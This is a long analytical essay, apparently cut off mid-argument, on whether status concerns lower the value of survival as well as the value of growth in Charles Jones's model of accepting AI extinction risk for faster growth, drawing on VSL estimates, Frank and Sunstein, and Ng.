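# Do preferences for relative consumption reduce the value of survival as much as the value of growth?

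## The trade between growth and extinction risk, and where other people's consumption enters

People have relative-consumption preferences when their welfare depends both on their own consumption and on how it compares with other people's. The idea is old. Adam Smith remarked that a woman needed better clothes in England than in Scotland to appear in public without shame, and Thorstein Veblen wrote about conspicuous consumption in 1899 (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001, *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*). When people have such preferences, a rise in everyone's income benefits each person less than the same rise would if only that person received it, because nobody moves ahead of anybody else.

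Economists have begun to model whether to accept some risk of human extinction in return for the very fast growth that advanced AI might bring. In his October 2025 slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, for example, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked what chance of killing everyone would be worth taking for growth of 10% a year. If status concerns reduce what people gain from abundance, the gamble looks worse. But extinction also ends all comparison, so a person who dies along with everyone else does not lose a place among the living in the same way as a person who dies while others live on. Do status concerns also reduce the loss from extinction, and if so, by as much as they reduce the gain from growth?

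### Utility, curvature and the zero point

Economists compare growth and death on a single scale, utility. Utility, written u(c), is the welfare a person gets from a year of consuming c. It rises with consumption, but each further dollar adds less than the one before. Jones illustrates this by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

How fast the benefit falls off is the curvature, γ (gamma). The standard formula is

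u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1,

where log is the natural logarithm and ū is a constant. It helps to measure c in multiples of today's average US consumption, so that c = 1 now. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility) every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units, however rich people already are, and utility has no ceiling. With γ = 2 the formula becomes ū − 1/c. The first doubling then adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and all the doublings after that, however many, add 0.25 between them. Utility can approach ū and never pass it.

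Most results in the field depend on this difference. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk under advanced AI, likewise notes that with curvature above 1, even extremely high consumption yields only finite utility, so accelerating growth is worth much less. Its preferred calibration has curvature above 1, but it also considers curvature of 1 or below because a few people with unusually low risk aversion may end up deciding whether to deploy.

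Utility has no natural zero, so an economist may assign any number to being dead, and the convention is to assign 0. The level of u(c) then matters, because a year of life must have positive utility if living is to be better than dying. With γ = 2, the term −1/c is negative at every level of consumption, so the constant ū has to raise utility above zero. This constant cancels when people choose between two levels of consumption, but not when they choose between more consumption and a better chance of surviving. Jones sets its value using evidence on how people trade money against small risks of death.

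### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death, scaled up to one life. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,400 more a year and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year. If $1,400 is just enough to make a worker take the riskier job, the worker's VSL is $1,400 divided by 1/10,000, or $14 million. Ten thousand such workers would together earn an extra $14 million a year, and on average one of them would die from the added risk.

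The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which 100,000 people each pay $100 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. The agency stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Much of the evidence does come from observed wages, though. Of the 26 studies behind the EPA's existing guidance, 21 examined wages and job risk, and the other five asked people to state their preferences.

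Jones uses a VSL of $10 million, and still did in the 2025 slides. Central official estimates are now higher. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with a table that took effect in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million and a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. In the transportation department's series, $10 million was about right for 2016 or 2017.

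The out-of-date figure does little harm because Jones uses it to calculate a ratio, v, which is the value of living one year divided by one year's consumption. He spreads $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 a year, and divides by consumption per person of about $40,000. The result is 6.25, which he rounds to 6, so living through a year is worth about six times what a person consumes in it. With current numbers, $14.2 million over 40 years is $355,000 a year, and average US consumption per person in 2025 was $61,285 according to FRED's *Personal consumption expenditures per capita*, a series from the US national accounts. The ratio is then 5.8 (own arithmetic).

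Dividing by 40 is more questionable, because it gives a year of life four decades away the same weight as next year. The health department discounts later years at 3%, which reduces the 40.7 years a 40-year-old can expect to live to the equivalent of 23.1 and gives a value of $611,000 per year of life. Dividing that by the same consumption figure makes v almost exactly 10 (own arithmetic again). Both 6 and 10 are defensible readings of the same evidence, and the choice between them makes a large difference in Jones's model.

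### Jones's first model

Jones set out the model in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and published a later version in an economics journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The figures below are from the working paper.

A society has an advanced AI and must decide for how many years, T, to run it. Each year of use raises consumption at rate g and carries a probability δ (delta) of human extinction. After T years consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones then simplifies further: all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and if people survive they consume the constant amount c for ever. With N people and a discount rate ρ on the future, expected welfare is

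e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ.

Now consider running the AI for one more year. Consumption rises by the fraction g, which is an amount g·c, and each unit of it adds u′(c), the extra utility from a little more consumption. So the benefit per person is g·c·u′(c). The cost is a chance δ of losing everything, and since being dead counts as zero, everything is u(c). The extra year is worth taking as long as δ·u(c) is no larger than g·c·u′(c). Dividing both sides by c·u′(c) gives Jones's rule:

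δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c).

Here v(c) is the same ratio as before, the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The society should keep going while v is below g/δ and stop when v reaches it. N and ρ drop out because the same people, over the same endless future, enjoy the growth or suffer the extinction. Caring more about future generations therefore doesn't change when to stop in this version, though it does in Jones's second model, where the economy also grows without AI.

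Take g = 10% and δ = 1%. With v = 6, one more year costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and brings in 10%. The society starts. As people get richer, however, v goes up, since they have more to lose and an extra dollar means less to them. It has to stop when v reaches 10. How much growth it gets before then depends on the curvature, as Jones's results show, with consumption in multiples of today's:

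| Curvature | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

The formulas in the second column follow from choosing ū so that v, the value of a year of life, equals 6 today. With logarithmic utility, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for v to reach 10. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and an extinction risk of 1% a year over that time leaves a survival chance of e^(−0.4), or 67%. With γ = 2, v rises linearly with consumption, so it reaches 10 and the experiment ends once consumption has risen by 57%.

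The two gambles also differ in how much they are worth (own arithmetic). Today's utility is 6 in both cases. Under logarithmic utility, survivors' utility rises to 10, and multiplying by the 67% chance of survival gives 6.7, which is 12% better than not taking the gamble. With γ = 2, survivors' utility rises to 6.36, and multiplying by the 95.6% chance of survival gives 6.08. The second gamble therefore improves expected utility by little more than 1% and carries a 4% risk of human extinction.

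At δ = 2% the society never starts, whatever the curvature in the table, because the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of a year's consumption and growth adds only 10%. The break-even risk is g/v, or 1.67% a year (own arithmetic), and Jones calls his two values of δ "completely made up". The result is just as sensitive to v. With the health department's discounting, v is about 10, and a 1% yearly risk is no better than break-even at the start. The 55-fold gain and the one-in-three gamble then both disappear, even though the danger of AI and people's taste for risk are unchanged.

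The risk people would accept also depends on their income. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, while someone at twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept less than 0.8% (own arithmetic from Jones's formula). In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), a piece by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones makes the same point about poor countries and adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. His results are best read as showing which quantities the decision depends on, and he cautions that they are neither predictions nor recommendations.

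The most important assumption here is that the certain death of 10% of the population is equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies. Jones's planner treats them as equivalent because each individual faces a 10% chance of death either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two differ, and says that this could justify more caution. He relies on the same equivalence in a shorter calculation in his 2025 slides, where he multiplies a 1% risk from AI by a $10 million VSL and concludes that a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid it, which is more than a year's output per person. The $10 million figure reflects trades that people make over their own risk of death when the people around them will go on living, but Jones applies it to a catastrophe that kills everyone. This introduces no error if welfare depends only on one's own consumption and survival.

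### Adding other people's consumption

In Jones's model, a person's utility, u(c), depends only on their own consumption, and the model has no term for anyone else's.

Relative consumption, r, can be included in a person's welfare by writing it as U(c, r), where c is the person's own consumption. Economists usually define r as either the difference between own and average consumption, c − c̄, or their ratio, c/c̄. In *Positional Preferences and Efficiency in a Dynamic Economy*, Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner (2020) likewise describe people in this literature as getting utility both from their own consumption and from how it compares with that of relevant others.

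An extra dollar for one person now raises welfare by two routes. It buys something, and it improves that person's standing. Alpizar and colleagues define the marginal degree of positionality, α (alpha), as the second effect divided by the sum of both:

α = (gain through relative consumption) / (gain through own consumption + gain through relative consumption).

α ranges from 0, where only the amount a person consumes matters, to 1, where only the comparison with others matters. It is the share of the benefit of an extra dollar to one person that disappears when everyone else gets the same extra dollar, because the difference c − c̄ then stays the same and the person gains no standing. With the ratio c/c̄, this holds exactly for someone at the average, and for everyone when the gains are equal in percentage terms.

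Anna and Ben each consume $60,000 and compare themselves with each other, and α, the weight on the other person's consumption, is 0.45. The simplest measure of Anna's welfare is her own consumption minus 0.45 times Ben's, which is 60,000 − 27,000 = 33,000, and Ben's is the same. If only Anna gets $1,000 more, her measure rises by 1,000 to 34,000 and Ben's falls by 450 to 32,550, although he can buy exactly what he could before. If both get $1,000 more, each person's measure rises by only 550, to 61,000 − 27,450 = 33,550, because the other's raise reduces it by 0.45 × 1,000 = 450. When only Anna gets the raise, the sum of their measures also rises by only 550, since her gain in standing is Ben's loss.

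The second case, with equal gains for both, is an across-the-board change, so no one's relative position moves. Growth in Jones's model is of this sort, since all N people consume the same c at every moment. Actual growth from AI might be uneven. Aronsson and colleagues allow people to compare themselves partly with foreigners, and in that case a boom confined to one country would improve its citizens' relative position and worsen that of people elsewhere.

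The value of 0.45 comes from a survey by Alpizar and colleagues, who asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica to choose between imaginary societies on behalf of a grandchild. In one of their illustrations, the grandchild earns either $2,500 a month in a society where the average is $3,000, or $2,040 in a society where the average is $2,000. Someone who finds the two equally good would give up $460 a month to live where the average is $1,000 lower, and so has an α of 0.46 on the difference measure, or 0.5 on the ratio measure. Over a series of such choices about income, the mean α was 0.45 with ratios and 0.40 with differences, after the researchers dropped the 13.5% of students whose answers were inconsistent.

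Few students had an α near the mean of 0.45. About 44% were below 0.1, and 31% were above 1, the most extreme answer the design allowed. The researchers suspect that some students followed a simple rule, always choosing the higher income or always the higher rank, to save effort or protect their self-image. Because these were hypothetical choices by students in one country, 0.45 is reasonable to use in an example but a poor basis for policy.

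The information α leaves out is at least as important for this question. Alpizar and colleagues point out that their method uses only the ranking of the alternatives, so any formula that gives the same ranking fits the answers equally well. Anna's 33,000 could just as well be 33 million or minus 5. A survey of this kind can therefore show how people trade their own consumption against other people's, but not how much better their lives are than death, or how much of that difference comes from doing well by comparison. The students chose only among societies in which both the grandchild and other people were alive, and the formula has no value for average consumption when nobody is alive.

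Other people's consumption could enter both sides of Jones's rule, δ × v(c) ≤ g. It could reduce the value of growth, on the right-hand side. It could also change the left-hand side, because v is based on the wages that particular workers accept for particular risks, and because u(c) is meant to measure everything a person loses by dying. A prior question is whether a planner should give preferences for relative consumption any weight. Aronsson and colleagues distinguish a welfarist government, which respects everything people care about, from a paternalist one, which leaves their concern for relative standing out of its objective.

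There are three possible answers. The first is that relative-consumption preferences reduce the value of growth but not the value of survival, so a society should accept less extinction risk than Jones calculates. This view draws on writing about safety regulation by the economist Robert Frank and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The second is that survival loses value too, because part of what a person loses by dying exists only while other people go on living, so the acceptable risk falls by less or not at all. The third is that no adjustment to the value of either growth or survival is justified, so the acceptable risk is the same as in a model where people don't compare their consumption with others'.

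## The case that growth loses value and survival does not

The argument that status concerns should make a society less willing to risk extinction comes from the economics of workplace safety. Frank and Sunstein (2001), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position*, argued that US agencies undervalue saving lives because they infer its value from individual workers' choices. A worker who accepts lower pay for a safer job falls behind other people. When a regulation makes everyone give up the same pay for the same safety, nobody falls behind, so each worker loses less welfare. People should therefore be willing to pay more for safety when everyone buys it together than when one person buys it alone. Frank and Sunstein concluded that an agency using a VSL of $4 million, a typical figure at the time, should use between $4.7 million and $7 million.

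### Why wages understate the value of safety

Their example has two workers, Smith and Jones (not the economist Charles Jones). Each can take a safe job at $300 a week or a risky job at $350, and safety is worth $100 a week to each of them. Each also cares about how his pay compares with the other's. Being ahead is worth an extra $100 a week, being behind costs $100, and being level makes no difference. Adding up pay, safety and standing gives these weekly values in dollars:

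| | Smith takes the safe job | Smith takes the risky job |
|---|---|---|
| Jones takes the safe job | 400 each | Smith 450, Jones 300 |
| Jones takes the risky job | Smith 300, Jones 450 | 350 each |

If Jones takes the safe job, Smith gets 400 by doing the same but 450 by taking the risky job, because he then earns more than Jones. If Jones takes the risky job, Smith gets 350 by doing the same but only 300 in the safe job, where the harm of earning less than Jones cancels the benefit of safety. The risky job is better for Smith either way, and the same reasoning applies to Jones. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both take the risky job and end up with 350, although both would have 400 if they could agree to take the safe one.

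An analyst who watched the two men would conclude that safety is worth less than $50 a week to them, since each turned it down for an extra $50, but it is worth $100. The example needs a fairly strong concern for status, because both men would take the safe job if being ahead or behind were worth less than $50 a week (own arithmetic). But real workers choose among many combinations of pay and risk, so even a weaker concern pushes them towards jobs with slightly higher pay and risk.

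The argument also requires that people compare themselves with others more on income than on safety. Frank and Sunstein cite a survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway in which 56% of people preferred a lower income that was above other people's to a higher income that was below other people's. They also cite David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite, who found that among women whose sisters had no job, those whose sister's husband earned more than their own husband were 16% to 25% more likely to work outside the home. Frank and Sunstein argue that people compare safety less because they can't easily see how safe other people's jobs are, and because safety is valuable mostly for its own sake. Time with a baby is similar, since a parent enjoys it about as much no matter how many other parents have it too.

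Frank and Sunstein concede that people may also care about relative safety, since a risk at work probably bothers them less when those around them face similar risks. Wages would still understate the value of safety if people cared more about relative income than about relative safety, but if they cared about both equally, the two effects would cancel. Frank and Sunstein give plausible reasons for their view of safety but no measurements. Researchers have since surveyed people about the question.

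### How much more people would pay together

Frank and Sunstein's lower estimate uses Dutch survey data. Huib van de Stadt, Arie Kapteyn and Sara van de Geer found that when everyone else's income rises by 10%, a family needs a rise of about 3.3% to feel as well off as before. For people with equal incomes, this means α, the degree of positionality, is about one third.

A worker earning $50,000 might give up $1,000 a year to reduce the yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000. Frank and Sunstein reason that a third of this sacrifice is a loss of standing relative to others, so the worker would pay another $333 if everyone else made the same sacrifice. This 33% increase would raise a VSL of $5 million to about $6.7 million.

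On their own assumptions, this adjustment is too small. If everyone pays the extra $333, that payment doesn't lower anyone's relative standing either, so people would be willing to add a third of it, or $111, then a third of that, and so on. The total is 1,000 + 333 + 111 + 37 + … = $1,500. The definition of α gives the same answer. A $1,500 cut for everyone reduces each person's welfare by only two thirds as much as a $1,500 cut for that person alone, so it is as bad for each person as a $1,000 cut for them alone. The correct increase is therefore 50%, which raises the $5 million to $7.5 million (own arithmetic). In general, each person would pay 1/(1−α) times as much if everyone paid as they would if they paid alone.

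Frank and Sunstein then note that colleagues usually share the same working conditions. Someone who joins a safer firm with lower pay falls behind friends and neighbours, but not behind colleagues who have accepted the same trade. If colleagues make up half of the people a worker compares himself with, Frank and Sunstein halve their adjustment to 17%, which gives a VSL of almost $6 million. The consistent adjustment is 25%, which gives $6.25 million. Giving up a dollar along with colleagues reduces welfare five sixths as much as giving it up alone, and giving it up along with everyone reduces welfare two thirds as much. Dividing 5/6 by 2/3 gives 1.25 (own arithmetic).

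An earlier version of the article, *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* (Sunstein and Frank 2000), described an increase of 25 to 50 percent as conservative. These percentages are the same as the two corrected figures, but this may be a coincidence, since the earlier version also has the dollar range of $4.7 million to $7 million, an increase of about 17 to 75 percent.

The upper end of that range comes from pay within firms. Most people would rather rank high than low among their colleagues, but not everyone can. Frank and Sunstein argue that firms therefore pay their most productive workers less than they bring in and their least productive workers more, which gives those at the bottom a reason to stay. The more people care about rank, the less pay should rise with productivity. In data Frank published in 1984, an extra dollar of productivity raised pay by 70 cents among real estate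 agents, 24 cents among car salespeople and less than 9 cents among research chemists, who work together most closely of the three.

Frank and Sunstein assume that real estate agents, who see little of one another, don't care about rank among colleagues. If so, the 30 cents missing from the agents' pay must have other causes. Frank and Sunstein round the chemists' figure up to 10 cents, add the 30 cents, and get 40 cents. On this estimate, a chemist would be equally happy with a $4,000 raise for himself alone or a $10,000 raise for himself and all his colleagues, so α is 0.6.

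They again suppose that colleagues make up half of a worker's comparison group. Giving up $1,000 for safety then costs the worker $1,000 of purchases and, on average, $500 of relative income. By the chemists' estimate, losing $500 alone is as bad as everyone losing $1,250. The lost purchases account for $500 of that, and the lost standing for the other $750. The worker would therefore pay $1,750 for the same safety if nobody lost standing, and a VSL of $5 million becomes $8.75 million. Unlike the Dutch adjustment, this one is consistent with the definition of α, which gives a factor of (1 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6) = 1.75 when half the comparison group shares the sacrifice and 2.5 when none of it does (own arithmetic).

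Frank and Sunstein describe their estimate as back-of-the-envelope. Pay may also be flat because firms can't measure productivity well, or because workers want insurance against being less productive than they hoped. Frank and Sunstein doubt that either explanation fits these occupations. But their correction works only if such causes flatten chemists' pay exactly as much as real estate agents' pay, and Frank and Sunstein have no evidence for that.

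### Putting the adjustment into Jones's rule

In Jones's model, growth and extinction risk affect everyone equally, so his planner must weigh consumption for everyone against safety for everyone. But his value of a year of life, v, comes from workers who each weighed their own pay against their own safety.

Let U be a person's welfare and U₁ the extra welfare from one more dollar when nobody else gets one. If everyone gets a dollar, each person gains only (1−α) × U₁. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner (2013), in *Discounting and Relative Consumption*, draw the same distinction between an individual's gain from consumption and the gain a planner counts when everyone's consumption rises.

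The benefit of running the AI for one more year is therefore g·c·(1−α)·U₁ per person instead of g·c·U₁, while the expected loss is still δ·U. Requiring the loss to be no larger than the benefit, and dividing both by c·(1−α)·U₁, gives

δ × v/(1−α) ≤ g, where v = U/(U₁·c).

This is Jones's rule with v/(1−α) in place of v (own derivation). The ratio estimated from wages is still v, because a worker choosing between jobs takes everyone else's pay as given. But a planner comparing growth for all with survival for all needs v/(1−α). With v = 6 and α = 1/3, a year of life is worth 9 years of consumption instead of 6. The highest yearly risk at which the society would start is g(1−α)/v, so status concerns reduce it by the share α. For 10% growth, it falls from 1.67% to 1.11%.

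Status concerns don't always change a planner's decision in this way. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner study how much a society should discount future consumption. In their model, the planner and a private individual use the same discount rate if α stays constant over time, because consumption today and consumption later lose the same share of their value and the loss cancels out. It doesn't cancel in Jones's problem because it applies only to growth. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner also cite some evidence that α rises as people get richer. If so, growth would lose even more of its value as AI raised incomes, and calculations that keep α constant probably overstate how much risk is worth taking.

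To find how long the society would run the AI under logarithmic utility, write a person's welfare as ū + log c − α log c̄, where c̄ is average consumption. When everyone consumes c, this becomes ū + (1−α) log c. As before, c = 1 today and v must equal 6, so ū = 6 and v(c) = 6 + (1−α) log c. With Jones's growth of 10% and yearly risk of 1%, the society stops when v(c)/(1−α) reaches 10. Solving for consumption at that point, c*, gives

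log c* = 10 − 6/(1−α).

The results are as follows (own arithmetic):

| Degree of positionality, α | Planner's value of a year of life today, 6/(1−α) | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 28.0 | 33 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 12.2 | 25 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 14 | 13% |
| 0.4 or more | 10 or more | 1 | 0 | 0% |

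The gamble also becomes less attractive well before the society refuses it. At α = 0.3, survivors' utility rises from 6 to 7, but with an 87% chance of survival, expected utility rises only to 6.07. The society would still accept a 13% risk of extinction for a gain of about 1% in expected utility.

The threshold of 0.4 is the same for every curvature, because the decision to start depends only on the value of a year of life today. But the threshold does depend on Jones's made-up yearly risk of 1%. In general, the society refuses to start once α reaches 1 − vδ/g. If the yearly risk were 0.5%, the threshold would be 0.7. If v were 10, as it is with the health department's discounting, a 1% risk would be too high for any α above zero. The proportional reduction is more useful than the threshold, because an α of 0.4 reduces the acceptable yearly risk by 40% whatever v and g are.

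### Where estimates of α fall

Estimates of α lie on both sides of 0.4. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner put the average in survey experiments, including the one by Alpizar and colleagues, at around 0.5. They report that Ronald Wendner and Lawrence Goulder argued for a value between 0.2 and 0.4, and that happiness studies such as Erzo Luttmer's suggest one close to 1. Frank and Sunstein's two figures, one third and 0.6, fall within this range. In the table, a society with an α of 0.2 would accept a 22% risk of extinction, and one with an α of 0.5 would accept no risk.

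Few people would accept what values close to 1 imply. Frank and Sunstein discuss surveys that ask what income a family of four needs to get along. The answers have risen about as fast as average income, which suggests that only relative income matters. If that were true, everyone could give up the same share of income for safety with essentially no loss of well-being, and no rate of growth in Jones's problem could justify any risk. Frank and Sunstein reject this purely relative view as extreme, partly because richer people tend to be healthier and live longer even if they don't report being happier.

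The calculation behind the 0.4 threshold also assumes that workers who accept lower pay fall behind everyone they compare themselves with. Under that assumption, the society would accept no risk at the survey average of α = 0.5. But if half of those people are colleagues who make the same sacrifice, the wage evidence already reflects part of the adjustment. The planner's value of a year of life is then v × (1 − α/2)/(1−α), which reaches 10 only at α = 0.57. At the survey average it is 9, so the society runs the AI for 10 years, multiplies consumption by 2.7 and accepts a 9.5% risk of extinction (own arithmetic).

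### Why the model has to match the wage evidence

Adding status to Jones's model need not change his answer. One example adds k × log(c/c̄) to his utility function, 6 + log c, where k measures how much people care about relative consumption. When everyone consumes the same amount, c/c̄ = 1 and the new term is zero. Utility is then the same as before at every level of consumption, so the planner still accepts a 33% risk of extinction, however large k is.

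An extra dollar brings workers in this model standing as well as purchases, though, so they give up less pay for safety than before. If k is 2/3, then α is 0.4 and workers value a year of life at 6 × (1 − 0.4) = 3.6 years of consumption. This corresponds to a VSL of about $6 million, but Jones started from evidence that it is $10 million. To match that evidence, the constant in the utility function has to rise from 6 to 10, and the society then has no reason to start (own arithmetic).

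The case for accepting less risk therefore depends on the wage evidence as well as on status. Workers demand a certain amount of pay for a given risk. If they value that pay partly for the standing it brings, which growth for everyone can't provide, then survival must be worth more of the things that growth can provide. Jones refits the constant in the same way whenever he changes the curvature. The result can be described as either a fall in the value of growth or a rise in the value of survival, because the decision depends only on their ratio.

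The calculation keeps Jones's assumption that a person loses as much by dying along with everyone else as by dying while others live on.

### Happiness research and extinction

Research on happiness gives another reason to think that growth adds little when everyone shares in it. Richard Easterlin found in 1974 that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that average happiness hardly changed as countries grew richer. A strong concern for relative income would explain this finding, now called the Easterlin paradox. The finding remains controversial. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner mention Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, who argued in 2008 that other researchers had overstated the role of relative income.

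Michael Plant, a philosopher who founded the Happier Lives Institute, has defended the Easterlin paradox. *Does economic growth meaningfully improve well-being*, a reply to him on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he mostly agrees with Easterlin and suggests looking for ways other than growth to improve wellbeing. Davis and Skott (2011) argued in *Positional goods, climate change and the social returns to investment* that the standard models in climate economics overestimate the social returns to investment because they ignore status effects. Both arguments are about the value of growth, and comparing growth with survival takes a further step.

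In *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance* (2010), Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist at Monash University, criticised other climate economists for concentrating on how to trade consumption today against consumption later. He argued that if climate change could cause human extinction, the right comparison is between the benefit of a little more consumption now and the whole value of the lives that people might otherwise live in the future. He read the happiness studies as showing that, above a comfortable level of income, more consumption brings no significant gain to society as a whole, once the gains people make over one another cancel out. Since life itself is worth a great deal, he concluded that the world should be willing to give up some growth for a better chance of survival.

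Ng illustrates this with income a century from now. Growth of 2% a year would make people slightly more than 7 times as rich as today, and growth of 1.8% would make them about 6 times as rich. He asks whether our grandchildren would want the extra 20% if it came with a much higher risk of catastrophe and a significant chance of never being born. He made the same point more briefly in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Yew-Kwang Ng on ethics and how to create a much happier world*.

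Ng had worked on extinction since at least 1991, when he wrote about decisions that might affect human survival, such as those on nuclear power and genetic engineering. If expected future welfare were infinite, the present generation would have to make enormous sacrifices to prevent even a minute increase in the risk of extinction. Ng argued that it is finite, because people can reach only a finite part of the universe, and that sacrifices can therefore be weighed against benefits. In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, Ng (2016) applied this to discounting. He argued that future welfare should count for less only because people may not be around to enjoy it, which justifies a discount rate of 0.01% a year or less.

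In the 2010 paper's simulation, consumption under business as usual grows by 2% a year for a century and by 1% a year for the next. With strong climate policy, it grows by 1.4% and then 1.6%. The policy also lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 0.03% to 0.02% in the second century, and from 0.04% to 0.03% from then on. It raises expected utility from 3,412 to 5,014, or by 47%. When Ng simulates a policy that shifts growth from the first century to the second but doesn't affect the risk of extinction, expected utility falls slightly, to 3,396.

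The simulation supports the present argument less than these totals suggest. It has no term for relative consumption. Ng uses the happiness studies only as a reason to assume a curvature of 2, and he leaves it to others to estimate the ratio between the benefit of extra consumption and the value of life. His numbers also give a year of life at today's consumption a utility of zero, and his total for the first century follows only if this is so (own check). In Jones's model, by contrast, a year of life today is worth six years of consumption.

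The entire gain in the simulation comes more than 200 years from now. Over the first two centuries, strong climate policy reduces expected utility from 203 to 180. Ng acknowledges this loss and attributes it partly to his leaving out benefits such as a cleaner environment and fewer disasters that kill millions without ending humanity. His numerical case for giving up growth therefore depends on how much people today care about the distant future. The adjustment based on Frank and Sunstein doesn't depend on this, because in Jones's first model the same people receive the growth and bear the risk.

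## The case that survival loses value too

Economists infer the value of survival from people who face a small risk of dying while almost everyone else lives on. If part of what those people fear is ending up worse off than the survivors, their VSL overstates what each person loses when everybody dies. A planner should then reduce the value of survival as well as the value of growth. A brief search found no economist or philosopher who defends this conclusion in print, so this argument is a reconstruction.

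The argument that survival loses value too could start from any of three claims: that people enjoy being alive partly because they enjoy their rank, that dying is worse when others live on to enjoy what the dead person misses, or that the whole value of life is relative.

### The pleasure of rank

The legal scholar McAdams concludes in *Relative Preferences* that some people find social position worth killing or dying for. He describes a mother who tried to have another woman killed so that her daughter could get onto a cheerleading team. He also mentions that enough Japanese workers die of overwork for the culture to have a name for it, karoshi.

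If so, rank may be a large part of what people lose when they die. But McAdams points out that competition for position is zero-sum, because one person can rise only if others fall. Extinction would end the displeasure of people who are behind as well as the pleasure of people who are ahead, so humanity as a whole would lose no rank. On this argument, VSLs overstate the loss from extinction because they include the pleasure of rank.

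Suppose that Anna and Ben each get 10 units of welfare from their own consumption, apart from how it compares with the other's. Anna consumes more than Ben, which adds 2 units to her welfare and takes 2 from his. If both die, Anna loses 12 and Ben loses 8. The total is 20, which is just the absolute part of their welfare, as the argument implies. But each would lose the same amount if the other survived, so the sum of their individual losses is already 20 and needs no correction.

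The cancellation holds for any number of people if comparisons are symmetrical. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins, 2021) measures a person's status by their average lead over people who consume less and their average shortfall from people who consume more. When leads and shortfalls have equal weight, status is proportional to the difference between a person's own consumption and the average, and these differences add up to zero across the population.

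Looking up may hurt more than looking down pleases, however. Hopkins compares this to loss aversion, and cites a study of consumption by Drechsel-Grau and Schmid which found that people compare themselves only with those above them. Let p be the weight on a lead and e the weight on a shortfall. Every gap between two people is a lead for one of them and a shortfall for the other, so

total status = (p − e) × (sum of all gaps),

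which is negative whenever e is larger than p and consumption is unequal (own derivation). If Anna's lead adds 1 to her welfare and Ben's shortfall takes 3 from his, they have 11 and 7. Extinction then destroys 18 units of welfare, not 20.

This is a real reduction, but the individual losses of 11 and 7 already include it. Adding up those losses and then subtracting 2 for status would count Ben's displeasure twice. Adding up VSLs, which are in dollars, gives more weight to richer people because an extra dollar matters less to them, but that problem would exist even if nobody cared about status.

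The usual method of estimating VSLs, which fits one value to all workers, doesn't seem to overstate the value of life by relying on people of high rank. The argument would be stronger if it did. *Policy Relevant Heterogeneity in the Value of Statistical Life* (Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak, 2011) estimated VSLs at different wage levels, using data on about 2,000 American men from 1993 to 2001. With the same data, the usual method gives $7 million to $8 million. That is close to the paper's estimate of $7.6 million for a man on the median wage, and well below its average of $10.7 million across all wage levels, which high earners pull up.

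Asymmetrical comparisons also make growth less attractive. If Anna's and Ben's consumption both double, the gap between them doubles too. Anna's status rises from +1 to +2 and Ben's falls from −3 to −6, so their combined loss from comparison grows from 2 to 4 (own calculation).

Some preferences about rank aren't zero-sum. McAdams lists several, including the wish not to be last. In a group of 100 people who care only about that, 99 are satisfied. In that case, extinction would also destroy a good deal of pleasure in rank, and individual VSLs would include that loss.

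### Missing what others go on to enjoy

The next argument is that death is worse for a person when others live on. Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction* calls a related fear "death-related FOMO" (fear of missing out). People who have it dread even a painless death because they are afraid of no longer existing.

A woman who dies at 40 loses the years she would have spent with her children and the music she would have heard. She loses them whether or not anyone else survives, because her loss is the difference between dying and the life she would otherwise have had. Dying in an extinction is less bad for her than dying while others live only if it is also bad for her, in itself, that others still have such things when she doesn't. Similarly, someone who has to leave a party early may mind less on hearing that it ended a minute later.

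Let L be the loss a person suffers by dying while others live. The comparative share of survival, β, is the share of L that exists only because other people go on living. A person who dies along with everyone else therefore loses (1−β) × L. If L is 100 units and β is 0.2, each person loses 80 units when everyone dies together.

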